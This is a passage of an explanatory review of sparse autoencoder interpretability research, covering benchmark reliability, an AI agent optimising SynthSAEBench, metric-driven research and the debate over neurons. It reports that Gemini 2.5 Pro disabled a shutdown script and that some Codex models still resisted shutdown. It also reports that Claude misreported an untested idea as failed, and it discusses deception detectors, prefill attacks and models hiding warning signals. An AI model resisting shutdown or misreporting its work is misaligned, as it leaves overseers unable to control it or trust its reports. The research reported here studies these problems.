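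One training run can therefore show clearly how a small change to an SAE affects reconstruction, but on most of the measures meant to be closer to usefulness, the result will mostly reflect chance. For these comparisons, the audit used only one language model, fairly short training runs and three runs per version, which is the bare minimum for separating the sources of variation. Much larger experiments would be needed to estimate the percentages precisely, but they would be unlikely to show that the noisiest tests are reliable.

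### An AI agent optimises the benchmark

In March 2026, two months before the audit, Chanin tried using an AI agent to improve SAEs. He gave Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model from Anthropic, a file of instructions and a server, and told it to raise scores on SynthSAEBench. In each round, Claude came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes, and wrote a report that it could read in later rounds. Chanin occasionally edited the list of ideas to try.

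F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. This was about the same as the supervised probes, which Chanin hadn't thought possible for an SAE. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimated that the highest MCC an SAE with 4,096 latents could reach was about 0.87, because he got that result when he trained a decoder on the features' true strengths.

Claude's final SAE was a Matryoshka SAE with five changes:

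- Training starts with more active latents than the target and gradually reduces the number.
- The smaller nested groups of latents no longer receive training signals from the intermediate groups, only from their own reconstruction and that of the full SAE.
- The encoder corrects its first answer before settling on the active latents.
- The loss gives slightly more weight to activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.
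- The SAE sorts its latents by how often they are active, so that common ones belong to the smallest group even if they started elsewhere.

The first two were already options in Chanin's code. Claude found the encoder and the weighted loss in published papers without prompting.

The encoder was the change that impressed Chanin most. It adapts LISTA, a 2010 method for finding sparse codes with a neural network. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that an ordinary SAE amounts to LISTA with a single step. Claude added a partial second step, which encodes the reconstruction error and adds 30% of the result to the first answer:

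new scores = z + 0.3 × W_enc(x − x̂)

The earlier example in two dimensions shows why this might help. Interference reduced the strengths of two features from 1 to 0.5, so the reconstruction contains only half of the activation. Encoding the missing half gives about 0.25 for both latents, and adding 30% of that raises their strengths to about 0.575. Repeating the full correction many times would bring them to 1.

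With more than about three steps, or with a learned value in place of the 30%, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs had failed in much the same way.

### Overfitting and noise

Claude made some mistakes that a supervisor had to catch. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It also tended to refine its first successes instead of trying something different.

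A more general worry is that an agent, which can try far more ideas than a person and keeps whatever scores best, may select changes that scored well by chance. If the scores of 100 useless changes vary at random around the starting point, the best of them will look like an improvement. A researcher who had used another AI system to design probes raised this objection when Chanin published his results. He said that much of his own system's early progress had come from "climbing randomness", so his team had reported its main results on separate data. He also pointed to an automated experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which the last "improvement" was a change of random seed. Chanin agreed that a lot of automated research would turn out to be like this, probably including some of his own.

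Luck can't explain most of the rise in F1 from 0.88 to 0.97. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design five times, the spread in F1 was usually too small to see on a graph. Noise is a more plausible explanation for the small contributions, such as that of the weighted loss. The bigger danger is overfitting to the benchmark. Claude developed and tested every change on the same artificial model, so the changes may work only for its 16,384 features, with their particular frequencies and correlations. Chanin suspected some overfitting and planned to build a range of models with different properties.

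Another researcher had independently set Claude agents to work on the same task and reported an F1 of 0.989, using a different change to the encoding. In this version, the SAE picks its active latents and then drops any whose removal wouldn't hurt the reconstruction. Its score is higher than the probes' 0.974 even though it uses no labels, but the two averages cover different features. The probes' average covers the 4,096 most common features, while an SAE's covers whichever features its latents happen to resemble. F1 on this benchmark therefore doesn't quite measure how many features an SAE has found.

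Chanin's attempts to confirm the improvements on real language models were inconclusive. The new encoder seemed to break with the 30% correction. With smaller corrections, he couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise in SAEBench, where TPP might rise while SCR fell. He thought sorting latents by frequency was almost certainly an improvement, but estimated that testing one change properly could easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. No later test seems to have resolved this.

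Other groups have since given AI agents similar work. *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026) is a benchmark of how well agents can do SAE research on their own. *The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026) described a system whose tasks include improving SAEs on real language-model activations. The main goal of that task is a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity on held-out data. Any improvement must also preserve the language model's behaviour, use more than a small fixed set of latents, and hold for two families of models. These conditions should catch lucky results and changes that work on only one model. They might not catch a design like Matching Pursuit, whose improvement in reconstruction on the artificial data was real but came with worse latents.

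## How far the metrics steered the research, and what was proposed instead

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its research on SAEs. It thought it would have progressed much faster by judging SAEs on practical tasks than by tracking the frontier between reconstruction and sparsity. The team had designed two of the leading SAEs on that frontier, so this is some of the best first-hand evidence that reconstruction and sparsity scores guided the research.

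Scores can mislead researchers in two ways. The first is the streetlight effect, in which researchers choose a question because they can measure the answer. It is named after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, though he dropped them somewhere else, because the light is better there. The second is Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which applies once researchers have chosen a score and started trying to raise it.

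SAE research has several clear cases of Goodhart's law. Absorption makes an SAE sparser without worsening reconstruction, and the Matching Pursuit design reconstructed artificial data best but was poor at finding the data's true features. The streetlight effect is harder to establish, because it depends on what people would have worked on if reconstruction had been hard to score.

### What the team said about 2024

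Nanda was blunter in a talk the day after the team published its statement. He said the team had "some pretty mediocre metrics", and described the attitude at the time as "this is a number and we can try to do better on this". He didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

New SAE designs had reduced the reconstruction error, but according to Google DeepMind's written account, the team didn't know how to interpret the improvement. An error of zero would have been fantastic but was unrealistic. The team couldn't say how small the error needed to be, or what an SAE with a smaller error could do that its predecessor couldn't.

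Scores on practical tasks are easier to interpret and to act on, for example when choosing a monitor. In the team's harmful-intent experiment, the probe on the SAE's reconstruction seems to have ranked an unfamiliar harmful prompt below a harmless one about 5% of the time, compared with at most 0.1% for the probe on the original activation.

This is one team's view in hindsight, from a document urging other researchers to adopt the team's new approach. But the team had little to gain from criticising its own papers, and its JumpReLU paper of July 2024 supports the account, because it had already called for evaluations closer to practical tasks. The team knew about the problem and carried on for months, as one would expect if ease of scoring helped to keep the work going.

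It is unclear how far this was true of other groups, because no one seems to have counted how many papers, or how much of researchers' time, went into improving the frontier. We can't tell from the number of new designs how many people worked on them or what they would otherwise have done. Google DeepMind wrote that SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify "the field's levels of investment", but gave no estimate of that investment.

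### Other reasons for the focus on SAEs

People had reasons to work on SAEs before there was a frontier to improve. In May 2023, five months before Anthropic published its first large study of SAEs, Olah described the company's research as laying a foundation for mechanistic interpretability by resolving superposition. Google DeepMind's team took up SAEs because they might lead to an interpretable representation of any activation. Reconstruction error is an obvious thing to measure with that goal, since whatever the SAE fails to rebuild is missing from its list of features. The goal led to the metric, and it seems to explain why people started working on SAEs better than the streetlight effect does.

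Researchers also lacked better measures of what they cared about most. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, is a personal essay by Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who led the work on TopK SAEs. He wrote that the strongest metrics anyone can think of give every existing interpretability technique a score of "precisely zero". Those metrics can't show which of two methods is better, so researchers use weaker ones that can. He added that nobody wants to write a paper that meets a stricter standard but looks no more impressive than the last one. Gao still believes in the ambitious goal, and his account supports a mild version of the streetlight effect.

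Nobody could check whether an SAE had found a language model's true features, because nobody knew what those features were. But researchers could have run a version of the later probing tests, which compared SAEs with simple baselines, from the start. Linear probes and labelled datasets were familiar tools long before SAEs, and Gao and colleagues used 61 such datasets in their 2024 study.

The intellectual appeal of the problem probably mattered too. Google DeepMind noticed that interpretability researchers, including its own team, were strongly biased towards exciting and complicated techniques. One commenter on its statement, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, blamed deference to Olah. The commenter's only evidence was how dominant the approach had been, so it is hard to give this explanation much weight.

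The availability of open tools is a weaker explanation than it seems. Public SAEs such as Gemma Scope made it much easier to write papers about SAEs, but they also helped critics, and several of the studies in which SAEs lost to simple methods used these public SAEs.

Scores may have had more influence on researchers' earlier decision to stop interpreting neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) write in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that researchers moved to SAEs and similar methods largely because the latents got better autointerp scores than neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give a broader set of reasons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*: neurons responded to unrelated inputs, automated descriptions fitted them badly, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Anthropic's blinded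 human ratings of 2023 had also strongly favoured latents, so automatic scores weren't the only reason.

Researchers who traced how a model reaches its answers also went a long time without making an obvious comparison. They used SAEs and related methods, and recent work had not included neurons as a baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) concludes that no one knows how much SAEs improved on neurons for this purpose.

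### The tests that changed minds were automatic too

Automatic scoring was not in itself the problem. A probe's AUROC is as easy to compute as an SAE's reconstruction error, and AxBench used a language model as its judge.

The more important difference is that the frontier compares SAEs only with other SAEs. It can show that one design is worse than another, but not that SAEs as a whole are worse than a different method. Comparing an SAE probe with a linear probe can show this. The later tests also measured something that people wanted for its own sake. Comparing the autointerp scores of latents and neurons also tests SAEs against an alternative, but a clear description of a latent doesn't show that the latent is useful.

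One reader of Google DeepMind's statement defended looking for lost keys under the lamp post first, "because you will find them faster if they are" there. This is sensible as long as the search moves elsewhere when the keys aren't found. On that view, it was reasonable to start with reconstruction and sparsity, but a mistake to keep improving them for so long without trying anything else.

### A long-term goal, a proxy task and simple methods

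Google DeepMind proposes starting from a long-term goal, or "North Star", such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers can't study those models yet, so they choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that should track the goal. For this goal, they might take a current model that behaves better in tests and try to remove the difference, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

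The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to their goal. It thinks reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test, because a slightly smaller error doesn't correspond to any clear goal. Extracting an objective that other researchers have hidden in a model passes the test.

A proxy task can be an experiment rather than a benchmark. For example, if researchers think they know why a model deceives people, they can predict which small change to the prompt should stop it, then try that change. The team wants ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks to be tested this way too.

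Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering with a direction built from a few examples, or reading the model's written reasoning. They should develop something more complicated only if these fail.

The team illustrates this with an investigation of a model that seemed to resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal. Its instructions warned that it would shut down before finishing them all, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They never needed to look inside the model. (Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally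 resisted after the same change.)

The plan lets researchers explore out of curiosity, without a task in mind, ideally in a setting where useful discoveries seem likely, but they should set a time limit. The team aims for two weeks. At the end, they look for a task that shows whether they have found anything real, and if they can't find one, they should usually move on.

### Goodhart's law and proxy tasks

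Goodhart's law also applies to proxy tasks. The team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when the model's reasoning contains an explicit admission, such as "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but would miss strategic deception.

Suppose 95% of the lies in the benchmark come with an admission, compared with 5% of the lies in real use. Researchers who picked the detector with the best score could then end up with the wrong one.

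| Detector | Lies caught in the benchmark | Lies caught in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every admitted lie and no others | 95% | 5% |
| Catches 80% of lies of either kind | 80% | 80% |

A researcher who picked the detector with the better benchmark score would get one that missed nearly every lie that mattered. Something similar has already happened with Wang and colleagues' probes for harmful requests, which performed very well on data like their training data but had mostly learned how the requests were phrased.

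The team advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy task. They should ask how it could diverge from the goal, what they would miss by looking only at the score, and what happens on different data. If the task stops tracking the goal, they should change it or choose another.

A reviewer of the plan asked how anyone would notice that this had happened, who was supposed to check, and when. This seems to be the plan's biggest gap. In the lie-detector example, researchers couldn't detect the problem from the benchmark score. They could find it by testing the detector on strategic lies without admissions, but if they had a good supply of those, they would probably have put them in the benchmark.

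Researchers can partly address this problem by using several proxies that are unlikely to fail in the same way, and treating disagreement as a warning. They can also train a model to have a known hidden behaviour, so that they know what a good method should find. The audit of SAEBench similarly checked metrics against artificial data with known features. But a model with a planted behaviour may not resemble one that developed the behaviour on its own, so these checks are also proxies.

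A test on current models could rank methods in the wrong order. A prefill attack makes a model begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is", in the hope that it will then reveal the secret. These attacks have worked very well, but one commenter on the statement expects them to work less well on more capable models that can recognise them, and suggested testing methods on models trained to do so. When the available proxy tasks are very poor, the team usually prefers to wait for better models. This is a reasonable use of researchers' time but could leave them with little time to prepare.

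One reader argued in a comment on Gao's essay that many practical approaches find a warning signal and then optimise the model against it. This rewards the model for hiding the signal, whether or not the misbehaviour goes away. The reader thought that a deeper understanding would let developers correct the problem at its source and might also be harder for a model to evade.

### The case for curiosity

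In a comment on Google DeepMind's statement, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning behind the plan. He argued that people who focus on impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years tend to steer away from important scientific work, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He thought it was almost impossible to say in advance how the biggest breakthroughs would be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories.

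Ngo suggested that AI research had gone wrong like this before. He argued that researchers in the field's first few decades were trying to understand cognition, but that with the rise of deep learning the field set this aim aside to optimise "more legible metrics". He admitted that it is easy to find support for this theory in hindsight.

The team had partly anticipated his argument. It granted that undirected research might produce more of the most important insights, and said its members disagreed about how much priority to give it. But it thought too many interpretability researchers already worked this way because they enjoy it, so the next researcher deciding what to work on should probably choose something more practical. It also argued that curiosity and practical tests are compatible, since both kinds of research need some contact with reality.

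That argument addresses how the field should divide its effort, but not Ngo's other worry, which was how this way of thinking affects the people who adopt it. The history of SAEs is an awkward example for his side, though, because researchers began with an ambitious scientific goal and still spent much of 2024 improving a number they couldn't interpret.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, disagreed with Ngo's broader complaint in the same comment that much of the safety field wasn't trying to solve the main problem. Shah thought the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo then clarified that practical interpretability wasn't his main target. He accepted that engineering could reduce risk, but wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about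 intelligence, because he thought success would otherwise depend on luck.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) made a similar case using the history of the telescope. In 1609, Galileo showed the Venetian Senate that his telescope could reveal ships long before the naked eye could see them, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical value to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader replied that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been thinking about major scientific questions. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story is closer to Google DeepMind's position, since Galileo had a question in mind and an observation that could help answer it.

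Even practical interpretability researchers disagree about when to use objective tasks. Jack Lindsey, who led the work on Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, told the Google DeepMind team that such tasks were useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research. The team thought this approach worked for his group because it had unusually good judgement and studied new models that few others had explored.

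*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by yogesh, criticises the compromise from the other direction, arguing that it is unstable. Interpretability researchers have to do extra work to look inside a model, but their methods then compete with simpler ones that don't require looking inside. Projects survive if they beat the baseline, whether or not anyone has understood anything. This is a real risk for research whose main product is knowledge. The team would presumably answer that a proxy task can test understanding directly, as the game of finding a hidden objective does.

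### Gao's alternative

Gao wants researchers to keep trying to understand neural networks fully. He says practical approaches are like looking for a bug by having a program print messages as it runs, where each message gives a small and perhaps misleading clue. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing and reveals mistaken assumptions all at once. He also expects understanding to last longer, because developers who know why a method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on a new kind of model.

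He thinks this work already has good ways to measure progress, and describes two. The first, a kind of test he and his colleagues tried in 2024, checks whether a model still performs well with activations predicted from descriptions of its features. The second tests circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers scramble everything that should be irrelevant if their explanation is right, and check whether the behaviour persists.

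Gao accepts that both tests have flaws and that researchers will find more flaws as they improve their scores. He sees this as normal for a healthy field and wants researchers to move to stricter tests over time. He and Google DeepMind agree that the field needs objective feedback, but disagree about whether it should concern the quality of an explanation or what someone can do with it.

As evidence of progress, he compares a 2022 circuit with more recent ones from his own team. The older circuit included over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. His team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it had trained those models from scratch to have few connections, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone can explain an ordinary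 model so simply.

One commenter doubted that the goal was possible. They argued that a modern model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that being certain of any answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao would accept answers that are more reliable but not certain, the commenter saw little reason to call his approach ambitious and the other one pragmatic. The commenter liked most of the research Gao recommended, so the dispute may affect how people describe their goals more than what they work on.

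### The older scores in 2026

Some researchers still used reconstruction and sparsity as metrics in 2026. *The Agentic Scientist*, from October of that year, made a better trade-off between the two the main goal of its SAE task, though with extra conditions. Other SAE papers from that year reported the older scores alongside newer ones. No systematic survey seems to exist, so it is hard to say how typical these papers are.

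Shabalin and Piotrowski's study, also from October 2026, shows what a wider set of measures can add. They compared neurons with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. To make the comparison fair, they kept only the 50 or so most active neurons on each token. They also trained a simple linear correction to the neurons' combined output, and the neurons did badly without it.

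| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the layer's output | Transcoders better |
| Match with the original model's predictions | Neurons better, after the correction |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets | Neurons equal or better in all eight comparisons |
| Readability of the strongest activations | Similar |
| Readability over a wider range of activations | Transcoders better |

Transcoders were clearly better than the neurons at reconstruction, but the neurons better preserved the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski concluded that some of what transcoders reconstruct isn't relevant to the model's behaviour. The neurons' advantage may be slightly inflated, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions.

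They also found that probing can be misleading, because a probe can score very well on a concept that no neuron specifically represents. They tested whether single neurons or latents could detect 1,500 specific two-word phrases. Neurons reached a nearly perfect average AUC of 0.988, but the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron almost never contained the right phrase. For transcoder latents, it did 75.6% of the time.

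Many of the transcoders' latents were near-copies of individual neurons. These copies made up most of the latents that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from different starting weights. In transcoders with about 32,000 latents, roughly 94% of the copies had a close match in the other run, compared with about 9% of the remaining latents. This may help explain why Paulo and Belrose found so much variation between SAEs, although their SAEs worked on different models, and other parts of the network may behave differently.

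### Goodfire's case for neurons

Two publications from Goodfire argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In one, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata reinterprets the evidence that had persuaded him and others that networks mix unrelated concepts. He had helped find some of that evidence. He now thinks the well-known neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars detected a V shape common to both.

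He thinks most other apparent mixtures arise because neurons gradually extend to related things during training. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might mistake the neuron for an arbitrary mixture.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 project, which he had started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definitions all differ, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

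Cammarata warned against treating the 90% as precise or trying to optimise it. The figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. He would have preferred not to give a single score, but when he removed it, early readers "felt unanchored without even a rough number".

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic measurements of another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by 2.9%, which they took to show that only strong activations matter much. However, under the scaling assumption used earlier for SAEs, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to dividing the training compute by about 1.8.

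They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- They used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that a simulation could have repaired.
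- They wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% result is the least informative, because random passages rarely expose a description that is too broad. The other two results come from harder tests. A wrong description is unlikely to produce text that activates a neuron so strongly, and many of the descriptions in EleutherAI's 2024 tests of SAE latents failed a similar test. The simulation resembles Gao's first test but covers only individual neurons. Gao wants to replace a model's activations with predictions without making the model worse, which is much harder because the errors would add up.

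All these results mainly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons have most of their influence when strongly active, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons less readable than transcoder latents over a wider range of activations. Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to follow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which favours neurons, acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many for a person to interpret easily.

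Several researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. (Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes talks with OpenAI about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work.)

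Another objection is that how readable a model looks depends on the text researchers use to test it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that people took up mechanistic interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. Results on ordinary text may not carry over to the situations that worry people most.

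Whether a neuron counts as a mixture of concepts also depends on what researchers measure. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output, not only at what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two questions, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture if judged by its inputs, but it contributes "John" to both answers. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

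In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published the same day in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons directly on practical tasks and compared them with trained methods. Neurons steered models about as well as those methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search. Like SAE latents, they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no labels or further training.
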